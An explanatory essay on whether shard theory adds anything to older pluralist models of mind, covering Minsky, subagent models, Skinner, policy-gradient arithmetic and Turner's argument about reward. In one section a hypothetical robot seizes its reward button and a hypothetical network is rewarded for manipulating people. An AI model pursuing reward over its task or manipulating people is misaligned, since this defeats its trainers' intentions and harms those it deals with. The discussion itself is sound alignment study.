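# What shard theory adds to pluralist models of mind: parts formed by reinforcement

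## Minds made of parts, and the separate question of where the parts come from

A pluralist model of mind is a theory in which behaviour comes from many parts with different aims rather than from one decision-maker. A simpler model is standard in economics and in much of the theory of artificial intelligence. In that model, an agent has one utility function, which assigns every outcome a number (higher for outcomes the agent prefers), and the agent acts to get the highest number it can. People fit this simpler model badly. They resolve to stop drinking and then drink, or put off for a month a task they sincerely want to finish. Pluralists explain this by supposing that more than one part of a person controls what they do.

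Shard theory is a pluralist model of mind set out in 2022 by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend). Like many others, they hold that minds have parts, but they also hold that reward builds the parts during learning and determines what each one steers toward. People dispute whether this claim about origins is true and whether it really adds to the older models.

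### Mindless agents and subagents with preferences

The best-known pluralist model in artificial intelligence comes from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the prologue, he proposes to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, though the word can misleadingly suggest little people. Singh (2003) explains in *Examining the Society of Mind* that an agent is any component of a mental process simple enough to understand, about the size of a subroutine in a computer program. In Minsky's model, intelligence appears only when many agents work together.

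In the section "Conflict", Minsky illustrates a divided mind with a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder adds to the tower and an agent called Wrecker knocks it down. Both work under Play-with-Blocks, which had to beat Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals to get control of Play, and Play in turn competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker stay at odds over whether the tower is high enough, their conflict weakens Play-with-Blocks, which can then no longer hold down its rivals. If the conflict goes on, it weakens Play as well, and Eat or Sleep may take control. Agents can also use one another without understanding what they use. In a later section, "Emotion", Work exploits Anger to stop Sleep.

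Subagent models instead start with the single agent of economic theory, which has a utility function, and put several such agents inside one mind. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers whichever pizza topping she already has, anchovy or mushroom, and so won't swap in either direction. No single utility function over toppings describes her, because it would have to rate anchovy both higher and lower than mushroom. Two utility functions can describe her if one subagent values anchovy at 2 and mushroom at 1, the other values anchovy at 1 and mushroom at 2, and the pair accepts a trade only if neither loses by it. Any swap would leave one subagent worse off, so that subagent vetoes it and she keeps what she has.

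Wentworth originally defended such preferences on the grounds that nobody could exploit a person who had them. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he withdrew the argument because preferences with gaps of this sort do commit their owner to a dominated strategy, one that some other available strategy matches or beats whatever happens. The committee still works as a description of the pizza-holder, but a reader commenting on the original post worried that a theory of subagents ought to mean something more substantial than that a mind's preferences are incomplete. The worry seems fair, since the derivation begins with a pattern of refused trades and ends with two utility functions that reproduce it, without requiring the brain to contain two separate parts.

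Other writers use the word more loosely. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, describes people as collections of subagents. In a short encyclopaedia entry, he ties the idea to the everyday remark that one part of me wants X while another part wants Y. He allows that these parts may be quite passive, such as different sets of beliefs that one system consults one at a time. The subagents in Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* have no straightforward hierarchy, unlike Minsky's agents, which have superiors and rivals. He therefore has to explain how the subagents behave consistently together, since many ways of combining several agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ranking.

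### Reward, credit and the definition of a shard

Pope and Turner take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a signal called the reward, and becomes more or less likely to act that way again. An everyday example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* introduces the other terms. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher.

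A woman tells a joke at lunch and her friend smiles. The smile triggers a signal in her brain's reward circuitry. In the technical sense, the reward is this signal, not the smile that triggered it. A reinforcement event occurs when the signal makes some of the computations in her brain more or less likely to recur. Before the smile, she had decided to come to lunch, remembered the joke, judged that the moment was right, and perhaps scratched her ear. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of those computations the reward strengthens. Pluralists were already familiar with this idea. A homework sheet in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Society of Mind* (2011) includes a question about Minsky's own theory of credit assignment, and describes what is evidently the same process: tracing a success or failure back to the resources responsible for it, and changing them so that they will be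 used again, or passed over, on similar problems.

Her policy is the mapping from what she observes to what she does, in every situation she might meet, and reinforcement events change it. Her world model is her internal representation of how things are and what would follow from her actions. It includes her beliefs that the friend works across the street, is free on Thursdays, and hates puns. She can learn most of this without reward, by expecting one thing and seeing another. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) argues that reward alone is too sparse to turn a random network into a capable mind, so it includes this kind of predictive learning alongside reinforcement.

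Suppose credit goes to the decision to come to lunch and to the telling of the joke. The next time the friend is nearby, the thoughts that led to the smile are more likely to come up, and they push her toward his company. CHAI calls the resulting influence a "friendship-shard". In general, a shard is a set of context-activated computations that influence decisions and were strengthened by similar past reinforcement events. "Context-activated" means that the computations are active in some situations and not in others. "Computations" is deliberately broad. Udell writes that the simplest shards are circuits that respond to a particular input with a rote behaviour and do not plan. He also expects there to be large shards clever enough to bargain with each other.

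The theory first appeared as a series of essays on the forum LessWrong. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began collecting them as *Shard Theory* in July of that year; the other two contributors were Charles Foster and Logan Smith. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced the theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. On this view, the friendship-shard and its counterpart in an artificial network arise in the same way.

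### What the parts are, and how they got there

The definition of a shard contains two separate claims. The first, the composition claim, is that a mind consists of many parts, each active in some situations. According to the second, the formation claim, credit assignment during learning creates those parts and determines what they steer toward.

In their encyclopaedia entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 (the latter a forum pseudonym) first describe shards as contextually activated computations that steer behaviour, in biological or artificial networks. That description could nearly apply to Minsky's agents. They then add that when a shard receives reinforcement, the circuits behind it grow stronger, so similar inputs will be more likely to trigger it in future. This is the beginning of the claim about how shards form, and it does not follow from the initial description.

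Minsky listed the questions separately. In "The Agents of the Mind", the opening section of his book, the heading "Authority" covers what happens when agents disagree, "Origins" covers where the first agents come from, and "Learning" covers how people make new agents and change old ones. Singh's review lists several of his answers about origins. Evolution supplies some agencies ready-made, the "protospecialists" that get an infant fed, warm and out of danger. Walking and language come from what Minsky called predestined learning, which runs under so many internal and external constraints that the result is more or less guaranteed. Children acquire many of their goals through the praise and censure of the people they are attached to. A thoroughgoing pluralist can therefore believe that some parts of a mind come from reward, some from the genes and some from a mixture, without changing his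 account of how the parts behave once they exist.

Suppose a translator has a text due at five and biscuits in the kitchen, and she keeps getting up from her desk and sitting down again. On Minsky's model, Work and Eat are competing for control. If the conflict goes on long enough, it weaken the agency above them, and a third activity can take over, so she ends up watering the plants. On the committee model, one subagent prefers finished pages to biscuits and another prefers biscuits to finished pages. Each can veto a move that would leave it worse off, so she should stay wherever she is. An observer could find out which model fits her better, but neither explains how she came to have a part that steers toward biscuits or a part that steers toward finished pages.

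These motives could have almost any history. Her desire for the biscuits might be inborn hunger, the result of years in which sugar was followed by reward, or something she picked up from colleagues who always took a break at three. Her diligence might come from her father's praise or from a resolution she made last January after losing a client. She could dither at her desk in exactly the same way whichever of these histories were true, so watching her is at most evidence for the composition claim.

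A fair amount of the evidence that defenders of shard theory offer would support any theory in which the mind has parts, whether or not reinforcement formed them. Udell suggests, for example, that shard theory might explain people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A coalition of shards keeps the drinking shard in check by avoiding anything to do with alcohol, until some reminder activates it and it takes over. This is a good explanation, but it relies on the parts conflicting and becoming active in particular surroundings, and a drinker whose craving was genetic would alternate in the same way.

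### When the formation claim would add something

Testing the formation claim therefore requires a discriminating prediction, one that follows from that claim but not from the composition claim or from the fact that neural networks generalise by similarity. A trained network tends to treat a new input as it treated similar old ones, even if it learned without any reward. So if the translator reaches for biscuits in a strange kitchen that looks like her own, this doesn't specially support shard theory, because the same behaviour follows from any account on which she carries old habits into similar places.

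A thought experiment can separate the claim that minds are made of parts (the composition claim) from the claim that reinforcement forms those parts (the formation claim). Two people eat the same biscuits in the same kitchen, equally often, for a year, but one takes a drug that blunts the reward from sugar. The composition claim gives no reason to expect a difference between them. Neither does similarity alone, since both have done the same thing in the same surroundings equally often. On the formation claim, the person not taking the drug should end the year with a strong biscuit-seeking part, and the other with a weak one or none, because the drug left little reward for credit assignment to distribute. A finer experiment could test what the part steers toward. If reward came reliably with the break from work and only occasionally with the sugar, the theory implies a part that steers the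 person to leave the office, whether or not there is anything to eat.

Anyone free to postulate as many parts as they like can fit them to any behaviour they have already seen, so explanations in hindsight are weak evidence. Udell rightly aims to predict, ahead of time, which specific values a learner will acquire under a given schedule of reinforcement. He writes that the attempt is "probably not going to pan out", and he names two rival theories that would make different predictions. In one, the learner ends up valuing a single proxy that happened to go along with reward in training, and in the other, it always ends up pursuing reinforcement itself. Both let reward shape the learner, but neither leads one to expect the many separate aims that Pope and Turner do. The formation claim adds something to pluralism only if it makes true predictions that its rivals don't.

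Opinions on whether shard theory adds anything to older pluralist models fall into roughly three groups. Defenders think it supplies a mechanism that the older models lacked, which can be used to predict which parts a given history of reward will form. Others find little in it except new names, since psychologists and AI researchers, including Minsky, had long ago written about reward forming the parts of a mind. A third group thinks the theory is right about simple learners but wrong about advanced ones, because as a system grows more capable, its many context-bound parts give way to a single goal or to the pursuit of reward for its own sake.

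## The case that shard theory adds something: how reinforcement is said to build the parts

Pope and Turner's proposed mechanism starts from three assumptions about a newborn's brain. The first is that the cortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's learning, starts out with largely random connections. The second is that the cortex learns by prediction, which machine learning researchers call self-supervised learning because nobody has to supply the right answers. The third is that it also learns by reinforcement from genetically hardwired circuits deeper in the brain, which respond to a few simple things, such as sugar on the tongue.

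CHAI describes the theories of prediction and reinforcement behind the proposal as grounded in neuroscience. The random start is more contentious, because it leaves little room for inborn values. In his overview of *Shard Theory*, Udell argues that we should expect the genes to do so little because the inborn reward circuits can't recognise anything complicated. They can detect sugar, but not a carton of apple juice or a friend, since the brain has no representation of those things until the child has learned one. If a grown woman cares about her friend, something must have tied her motives to a concept she learned, and the theory's defenders propose that reinforcement did this.

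On AXRP, Pope also pointed to blind people, who have much the same moral values as sighted people despite growing up on very different sensory data. Evolution can hardly have given them a special way of learning, so he concludes that people can learn morality from quite varied experience. That may be true, but inborn values wouldn't depend on eyesight either, so they would explain the similarity just as well.

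### From a lucky grab to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to want juice. At first she has a few reflexes, such as sucking, and otherwise moves more or less at random. One day her flailing brings a juice pouch to her mouth. The sugar activates her reward circuits, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that were running beforehand, including the one that moved her hand toward a shiny pouch in the middle of her view. At this stage the juice shard is barely more than a reflex that makes her a little more likely to reach for a pouch the next time she sees one there.

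Udell guesses that an inborn circuit could assign credit by a crude rule, strengthening whatever was running in the last thirty seconds and wasn't running just before that. If the baby happened to kick her left leg as she reached, this rule would mistakenly strengthen the kick too. Reaching keeps producing juice, so it keeps gaining strength. Later rewards follow kicking only by chance, so Udell expects such accidents to survive as tics at most.

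Reinforcement also links useful habits together. Suppose the pouch is across the room and she howls until her father brings it over. The sight of it triggers her reach, and the sugar that follows strengthens both the howl and the reach. Udell uses a lollipop in his version of this example, and he calls the small pieces, such as the reach for a bright red disc, subshards. A typical shard is a chain of many subshards, and it responds to more situations than any one of them would alone.

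Meanwhile the baby is learning how the world works, mostly by prediction. She learns that the pouch is still behind her when she turns away, and that there are more in the fridge. A habit that uses this knowledge gets her more juice, and so more reward, than one that works only when she sees a pouch, so reinforcement favours it. On Pope and Turner's account, the shard thus comes to steer toward juice as she understands it, even when it is out of sight, and no longer just toward a silvery shape.

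By the time she is three or four, she can imagine several courses of action and compare them before acting. In shard theory, a planner does this, and the theory's defenders describe shards as making bids to it. A bid is anything that biases her planning. Suppose she remembered drinking juice while she was deciding what to do after her nap, and she went to the kitchen and got some. The reward strengthened whatever had brought up the memory, so the memory is now more likely to come up when she is deciding what to do. If a thought has never helped to produce a plan for getting juice, her juice shard has no special tendency to bring it up, however useful it would be. A little strategist inside her head might try the thought anyway, so this is one of the places where the formation claim leads, at least in principle, to a different expectation about behaviour.

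A person's own thoughts can activate a shard. On AXRP, Pope gives the example of someone with a shard that pushes his thoughts in a politer direction when he is thinking rudely. The reward involved need not be visible to an onlooker.

Nobody has specified what form the bids take, how much each one counts, or how the planner combines them. Without weights for the bids, nobody can calculate which plan should win. When Filan asked whether any given shard can both suggest options and judge them, Pope reasonably declined to take a view, because he had no evidence for favoring one answer over another.

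### Why shards are not full subagents

Pope and Turner insist that shards aren't full subagents like the members of Wentworth's committee, though the talk of bidding makes them sound that way. A committee member has preferences over all the outcomes that might come up for a vote, while a juice shard has none about most of them. It may be inactive for days, and in its simpler forms it repeats habits that used to work instead of searching for new ones. Pope and Turner guess that even the most sophisticated shards have no world model separate from the rest of the mind. They didn't want readers to picture shards as homunculi, little people in the head whose own minds would also need explaining.

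The guess about world models is less certain than the rest, and Udell leaves open whether shards share the circuits that recognise things. If they do, the person has a single world model, but if each shard has its own circuits, each has its own way of categorising the world. Ordinary experience gives some support to separate models. People who are upset find it easier to remember other upsetting things, and the memory that juice tasted sweet is a tiny model of what happens when you drink it. If different memories come up with different motives, each motive comes with a partly different picture of the world.

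### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

According to the formation claim, reward determines what a shard steers toward, but Turner devotes one of the essays in *Shard Theory* to arguing that shards generally don't steer toward reward itself. Pope compares reward to a chisel shaping a statue, because reward shapes the values without becoming one of them.

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting litter in a bin. While the robot works, its computations probably concern litter and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button changes it. Turner sees no reason why it should then seize the button. Nothing has ever strengthened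 a tendency to act for the button's sake, and the robot can foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would turn it into a machine that leaves litter on the ground. Udell makes the same point about heroin. Most people know that it would massively activate their reward circuits, but they avoid it because they can foresee what it would do to everything else they care about.

Training needn't produce agents that want high reward, though a standard reply is that it ought to, because it selects for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for the spread of genes and did not produce animals whose aim is to spread their genes. Selecting for one thing also selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only at the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red thing there, training favours the pursuit of reward, of exits and of red things equally. A desire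 for reward could still be likely, depending on how credit assignment works in the particular case.

### Two rewards, worked by hand

Turner's argument is mainly about policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning methods that raise the probability of actions followed by reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out one of the simplest. It is easy to apply to a baby whose brain registers only two things. Let x_J be 1 when she sees juice and 0 otherwise, and let x_R be 1 when she predicts reward and 0 otherwise. Each has a weight, w_J or w_R, and together they fix p, her chance of grabbing:

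p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_J x_J + w_R x_R))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.50, large positive numbers come out close to 1, and large negative ones close to 0. After each opportunity to grab, every weight changes by

a r (y − p) x

where a is the learning rate, r is the reward, y is 1 if she grabbed and 0 if she didn't, and x is the input that goes with that weight. With the learning rate and the reward both at 1, a rewarded grab adds (1 − p) x. An unlikely grab therefore teaches her more than one she was almost certain to make, and a weight changes only if its input was active at the time.

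A hypothetical baby, Mia, starts with both weights at 0, so her chance of grabbing is 0.50. She sees juice and isn't predicting anything. A rewarded grab raises w_J to 0.5 and her chance of grabbing to 0.62. A second rewarded grab adds 0.38, which brings w_J to 0.88 and her chance of grabbing to 0.71. Her w_R is still 0 because she wasn't predicting reward either time.

Leo starts with the same weights, but he sees the juice and predicts reward. His first grab adds 0.5 to both weights, which raises his chance of grabbing to 0.73. His second adds 0.27, bringing each weight to 0.77.

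| | w_J | w_R | Chance of grabbing: juice seen, no reward predicted | Chance of grabbing: reward predicted, no juice seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, after two rewards | 0.88 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Leo, after two rewards | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Mia and Leo did the same thing for the same reward. Reward alone caused Mia's new habit, but the prospect of reward doesn't trigger it. For Leo, the prospect of reward is just as effective a trigger as the sight of juice. Turner's conclusion therefore depends on what was active when the reward came.

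Turner accepts that reinforcement can make people care about reward itself. In his example, someone who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be strengthens that thought, and doing so repeatedly will make them care more about reward. His original reason for thinking this unusual was that thoughts about reward come late, after reinforcement has already built other motives. That sounds right for babies, who know nothing about their reward circuits. In 2025, though, he conceded that language models learn the concept of reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so his reason doesn't hold for them. He had also noticed a difficulty with people, because he thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

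A learning method can exist to increase reward without making reward the learner's goal. Williams proved that, on average, his rule moves the weights in a direction that raises expected reward, and he stressed that it does so without estimating that direction or storing the information needed to estimate it. In Mia's case, the rule that changes her weights tends to increase reward, while her policy responds only to juice. Some of the disagreement with Turner seems to come from using the word "agent" for both the rule and the policy. A more serious objection is that people plan, at least when a decision matters, so an argument about a method that never plans may not apply to them. Turner expects similar conclusions for learners that plan, but he thinks the details will substantially affect which values they acquire.

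The arithmetic also fits Udell's prediction that simple learners pick up many proxies for reward at once. Two things accompanied Leo's reward, and he came to respond to both. If ten had accompanied it, this rule would have strengthened his response to all ten. The rival view, that a learner settles on a single proxy, would require something to suppress the other nine, and nothing in the rule does that.

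### What reward adds to practice

*Lecture 20*, a set of University of Toronto slides by Grosse and Ba, compares the policy gradient update with the update for logistic regression, an ordinary method of learning from labelled examples. The policy gradient update differs only in that it uses the action the learner happened to take in place of a correct label, and multiplies the change by the reward. When every grab earns a reward of 1, the multiplication has no effect, so Mia would have finished with exactly the same weights if she had been copying a teacher who grabbed the juice both times.

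Suppose instead that each grab brings her a reward of only 0.2. Two grabs now take w_J to about 0.2 and her chance of grabbing again to 0.55, although she has practised just as much. Copying the teacher would still have brought that chance to 0.71. This is a simplified version of the biscuit experiment, with the weaker reward in place of the drug, and it produces the result the defenders need, a weaker motive after the same acts in the same surroundings. It shows that the prediction follows from the rule, but not whether brains use a rule of this kind.

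The same example raises a difficulty for defenders of shard theory. Mia's behaviour depends on context, since she is keener to grab when juice is in view, but she has only one sum with two weights, and no part that anyone would call a juice-seeker. Reinforcement can therefore produce context-dependent behaviour, which people often cite as a sign of shards, without producing separate parts.

For separate parts to form, rewards for different tasks would have to change different areas of the network. One early statement of the theory describes a hypothetical three-layer network that is rewarded for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer can handle only one of these tasks, and reward for a task changes only the layer that handles it. Reward for helping never alters the maths layer, so that layer never learns to value helping anyone, and the layers can reasonably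 be treated as agents with different values. In real networks specialisation is much looser and credit assignment is noisy, so the same statement describes shards as dense regions in a continuous spread of specialised computations. Only experiments can settle whether trained networks contain parts even that distinct.

### Chan's comparison with other models

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan compared shard theory with three other ways of modelling an agent. A baby who keeps switching between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice looks irrational under the rational-agent model, which gives her a single utility function. The switching is expected under shard theory because she has a shard for each, though any pluralist could give a similar explanation.

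In subagent models, each part is itself a roughly rational agent, whereas a shard may be a reflex that hardly ever activates. Subagent models also often allow for desires that evolution installed, whereas shards have to be learned. Chan's last comparison was with Steven Byrnes's learning and steering model, which divides the brain into a large subsystem that learns from scratch and a much smaller, mostly inborn one that guides it. Chan described the inborn subsystem as containing social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe. In shard theory, by contrast, a child has no inborn tendency to listen to authority. Any such tendency comes from what her reward circuits have reinforced.

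Chan concluded that shard theory is more general than its rivals about what the parts can be, but more specific about where they come from. The claim about origins matters more for deciding whether the theory adds anything, because saying that past reinforcement produced every part rules out parts with other origins and could turn out to be wrong.

Sotala and Byrnes both thought the comparison overstated the differences. Sotala replied that his subagents can also be inactive most of the time, and that he had already distinguished those that plan from those that mostly carry out reinforced habits. Chan agreed that this work was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind. Byrnes more or less endorsed the claim that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are inborn. He counts the grimace of disgust and the feelings that go with it as inborn, but thinks that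 people learn the concept of disgust and, for the most part, which situations provoke it. After these corrections, shard theory contrasts most clearly with models in which evolution supplies ready-made desires.

### Gaps in the account

Chan also complained that nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a trained network. Since then, defenders have said more about how shards behave than about how to identify one.

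Pope and Turner don't specify the algorithm by which the brain assigns credit. Suppose the baby's mother always sings while fetching the juice. Under Udell's thirty-second rule, the baby's responses to the singing gain strength along with the reach. If credit went only to the last two seconds, sucking would get nearly all of it. Under Williams's rule for delayed reward, a single reward at the end of an episode adjusts the weights for what happened at every step. These rules would produce different shards from the same childhood, so predicting a child's values from her rewards requires knowing which rule her brain uses.

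Learned reinforcers are another gap. Adults find money and exam results rewarding, but those rewards can hardly have been specified in the genes. Shard theorists disagree about whether the reward circuits can draw on what a person has learned. On AXRP, Pope said that people do develop internal rewards during their lives, and he borrowed Byrnes's phrase "RL on thoughts" for the way the brain rewards some ways of thinking over others. Allowing private, learned rewards to build shards greatly extends what the theory can explain, but it also means that a defender can always suppose such a reward when a motive is hard to explain, just as the older pluralists could always suppose another part.

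Shard theory doesn't have a worked-out account of imitation either. A boy might want a skateboard because his sister has one, even though he has never had any reward from skateboarding. The juice example doesn't explain how he came to want it.

After Pope suggested that abstract reflection seldom affects what people eat, Filan told him that he is a vegan on principle, not because he dislikes the taste of meat. Pope replied tentatively that people tend to acquire a preference for symmetry among their beliefs, which can lead them to extend moral concern to animals. Udell sees moral philosophy as a negotiation in which shards look for one rule that satisfies each of them in the situations where it is active, while the rule's implications elsewhere are left to chance. Both ideas are worth pursuing, but neither includes a history of reward that would produce the preference for symmetry or the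 skill at negotiating, and the claim that reinforcement forms shards needs one.

Udell's largest worry about the theory is that people get better at credit assignment as they age. An older man can often tell which of his past decisions was bad, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. If inborn circuits assign credit without access to what he understands, growing wiser shouldn't change which of his computations get stronger. Udell suggests that shards may learn to influence what the brain's predictive learning works on, for instance by keeping certain thoughts out of mind so that they go unrewarded. One proponent has deliberately tried something similar, repeating to himself after a success the thoughts he wanted to strengthen, though he admits this is a hunch. Udell calls his own suggestion underexplained and grants that confusions of this kind might well falsify the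 theory.

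## The case that it renames older ideas: earlier theories in which reward forms the parts

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, reviewed Pope and Turner's original post after shards had become a common topic on LessWrong. He thought most of its claims were at least roughly true, and he credited it with getting some people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values. But he wrote that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". He thought others had already made them, mainly in work on multi-agent models of mind and on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and learns from its errors.

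Kulveit thought most of shard theory's new claims were confused, such as the claim that the genes have no access to human values. If he is right on both counts, hardly anything in shard theory is both new and true. He also objected that the vocabulary makes it hard for people who know only the word "shard" to find the earlier research, and for people who know that research to join the discussion. He suspected that LessWrong encourages this renaming, because its members get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to the old one.

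Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher with a background in neuroscience, joked in a footnote that much of shard theory, and of reinforcement learning of its kind, amounts to "reinventing behaviourism", but for programmed agents that behaviourism describes correctly. Behaviourism was the school of psychology that explained what people and animals do by their history of reward and punishment, with little or no appeal to inner goals. Most psychologists eventually decided that it left out too much, but it could still be correct for a simple policy gradient agent, which really does just repeat what reward has strengthened.

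Replying to the comparison that Chan had posted as LawrenceC, Sotala objected that the subagents in his own essays already sent competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner. The mechanism chooses partly by reinforcement learning and partly by which subagents have predicted well in the past. Chan apologised for not having reviewed those essays, but still found it odd to speak of a "habitual" subagent, since "agent" implies a goal. Sotala said he had drifted toward words like "parts" for that reason.

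Another reader noticed that neuroscientists already describe the lamprey, a primitive fish, in terms of bids. Each region of its pallium, the structure that became the cortex in other animals, handles one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest. The regions send signals to the striatum, which lets only the strongest through to the muscles. The reader took this as support for shard theory, but it supports only the composition claim, because evolution, rather than reward, could have formed the region for fleeing.

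Turner has answered a similar complaint from the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. Writing as ricraz, in *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo said he felt frustrated whenever shard theory came up in conversation. Its literal content seemed to him to be something many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is just a set of heuristics. Turner replied that he had always taken this assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions. He had in mind "a bunch of interchaining and interlocking heuristics from which intelligence is gradually constructed", and he cared most about how that construction happens. He also said he had felt gaslit by people who told him that everyone already knew this, or that they had invented it themselves, but who didn't seem to understand it. He stopped writing about the theory and went to look for experimental results.

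Pope and Turner don't claim to have discovered reinforcement, and by CHAI's account they start from existing theories of it. A critic can show that their claim about how the parts form is also old by pointing to several earlier theories in which reward forms the parts of a mind and determines what each one is for.

### Selves that belong to occasions

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner readily accepted the composition claim. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 23* (2023) quotes him as writing that a single skin holds several people, if a person is "an integrated and organized system of responses". In the chapter on the self in his 1953 textbook, he explained that these persons form because responses reinforced on one kind of occasion group together, separately from those reinforced on another. A man may be pious in church on Sunday and ruthless in business on Monday, and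 Skinner thought him no more inconsistent than the surroundings that had shaped his behaviour. Trouble starts when the occasions overlap, for example if the preacher asks him to think about his business practices.

Skinner also recognised systems of responses that occur in many situations because they lead to the same reinforcement. On this view, when someone proposes ending a meeting that has run into the lunch hour, the hungry man in him is speaking. Skinner explained Freud's divided mind in the same way. The id is the behaviour that food, sex and other basic reinforcers maintain. The superego is the behaviour that a community reinforces because it keeps the id in check. Their separate histories of reinforcement explain which responses belong to each system and why the two conflict.

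This is very close to the definition of a shard, with responses in place of computations. Skinner would also have expected the person whose drug blunts the reward in the biscuit experiment to have a weaker habit, so the experiment can't distinguish his theory from Pope and Turner's.

Skinner and shard theory differ about aims. Skinner held that a man who opens drawers, looks under magazines and says he is looking for his glasses is doing what has led to finding glasses before, and that an inner picture of the glasses explains nothing. His account fits a newly formed shard, which is hardly more than a reflex, but not the older child in Pope and Turner's example, who thinks of the juice in the fridge and plans how to get it.

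Skinner warned that people easily overestimate how unified the groups of responses he called selves are. Treating such a group as a person makes this worse, he wrote, because it leads people to expect a consistency that isn't there. He preferred to talk about which responses grow stronger or weaker together. His warning applies equally to shards. Following it, one would say that Mia grabs more often when she sees juice, without describing a juice-seeker inside her.

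John Dollard and Neal Miller, two Yale researchers who set out in 1950 to restate Freud in terms of learning, gave a more exact account of inner conflict. They drew on experiments with rats that were trained to run down an alley for food and then given an electric shock when they reached it. The food gave the rats a tendency to approach, and the shock gave them a tendency to avoid. Both tendencies are stronger near the food, but avoidance falls off more steeply with distance. A rat that starts far away therefore runs forward, slows down, and wavers where the two are equal.

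Suppose the rat's tendency to approach has a strength of 60 at the food and loses 10 with every metre, while its tendency to avoid starts at 200 and loses 100. They are equal where 60 − 10d = 200 − 100d, so the rat stops about 1.6 metres short. If it is hungrier, and the tendency to approach is 40 stronger everywhere, it stops at about 1.1 metres, where the conflict is more intense because both tendencies are stronger. The numbers are invented, but Dollard and Miller did assume that avoidance weakens faster with distance than approach does. That assumption leads to a definite prediction about a conflict between two parts that reward and punishment created. Nobody can yet make such a prediction for two shards, because their bids have no stated weights.

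Dollard and Miller treated thoughts as responses too, so that reinforcement could strengthen or weaken them. If a thought makes someone anxious, dropping it relieves the anxiety, and the relief reinforces avoiding the thought. They explained repression this way, and Skinner's explanation was much the same. The relief resembles the private rewards for thoughts that Pope discussed on AXRP. It could also partly explain Udell's suggestion that shards learn to keep certain thoughts out of mind, since the drop in anxiety would reward them for doing so.

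The behaviourists had answers to two questions that shard theorists have left open: how things like money come to reinforce, and why people imitate each other. Skinner held that money reinforces because it has so often come before things that already reinforced. Miller and Dollard proposed an explanation of imitation in 1941, using the example of two brothers. The older boy has learned that his father's footsteps on the stairs mean sweets, and he runs to the door. One day the younger boy happens to run behind him and gets a sweet as well. He doesn't know what the footsteps mean, so the sweet strengthens his tendency to run when his brother runs. After enough successes of this kind, he copies his brother in other things. This account may well be too simple to explain why a boy wants his sister's skateboard, but it does trace imitation to a history of reward.

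### How machines divided the credit

Anyone who builds a learning machine has to decide exactly what reward will change, while a psychologist can say that it strengthens whatever led up to it and leave the details for later. Alan Turing described one solution in 1948. When his imagined machine had no instruction for a situation, it chose one at random, recorded it tentatively and acted on it. A pain signal then cancelled all the tentative instructions, and a pleasure signal made them permanent.

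Minsky began with the same problem, decades before *The Society of Mind*. In 1951 he and a colleague built a machine with about forty artificial nerve connections, and his 1954 doctoral thesis dealt with such networks. Each connection in the machine briefly recorded whether it had just carried a signal. When the operator gave a reward, the connections that had just carried a signal became more likely to carry one again. This rule assigns credit by recency, like the thirty-second rule that Udell guessed at, and leads to the same mistakes.

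In a survey of artificial intelligence in 1961, Minsky gave a simple formula for reinforcement, which psychologists were already using for animals. If p is the chance that an animal turns right, a reward for turning right changes it to

θp + (1 − θ)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the animal learns. With θ at 0.8, one reward takes a chance of 0.50 to 0.60, but a chance of 0.90 only to 0.92. As in Mia's case, a reward teaches more when the act was unlikely.

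Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in the same survey. A chess program learns whether it has won only after a huge number of internal decisions, and it has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Minsky suggested rewarding the program for solving subproblems along the way. He also described an extra device that would learn which signals tend to come before reward and then issue its own rewards when those signals appeared. A learner with this device could eventually do without its trainer, but Minsky saw a danger that its values might drift. He added that the device could also judge imagined situations, and that combining it with a way to predict the results of actions would give the machine some ability to plan.

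By 1961 Minsky had reward, credit assignment, learned reinforcers and a rudimentary world model. He had also noticed that the order of training matters. A learner builds later ideas on its early ones, which makes the early ones hard to replace, so he thought that people should choose very carefully what their machines learn in infancy. In *The Society of Mind* he added the parts. One section describes a firm whose owner tells the manager to increase sales. The manager tells a salesman to sell more radios, and he lands a large order, but the firm can't get enough radios to fill it. If each agent earns credit for meeting its superior's goal, the salesman deserves a reward, which would teach him to pursue orders. He gets nothing if agents earn credit only when the goal at the top is met, and under that policy he would learn to pursue orders that the firm can fill. The example illustrates the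 formation claim, because the way credit is assigned determines what the part steers toward.

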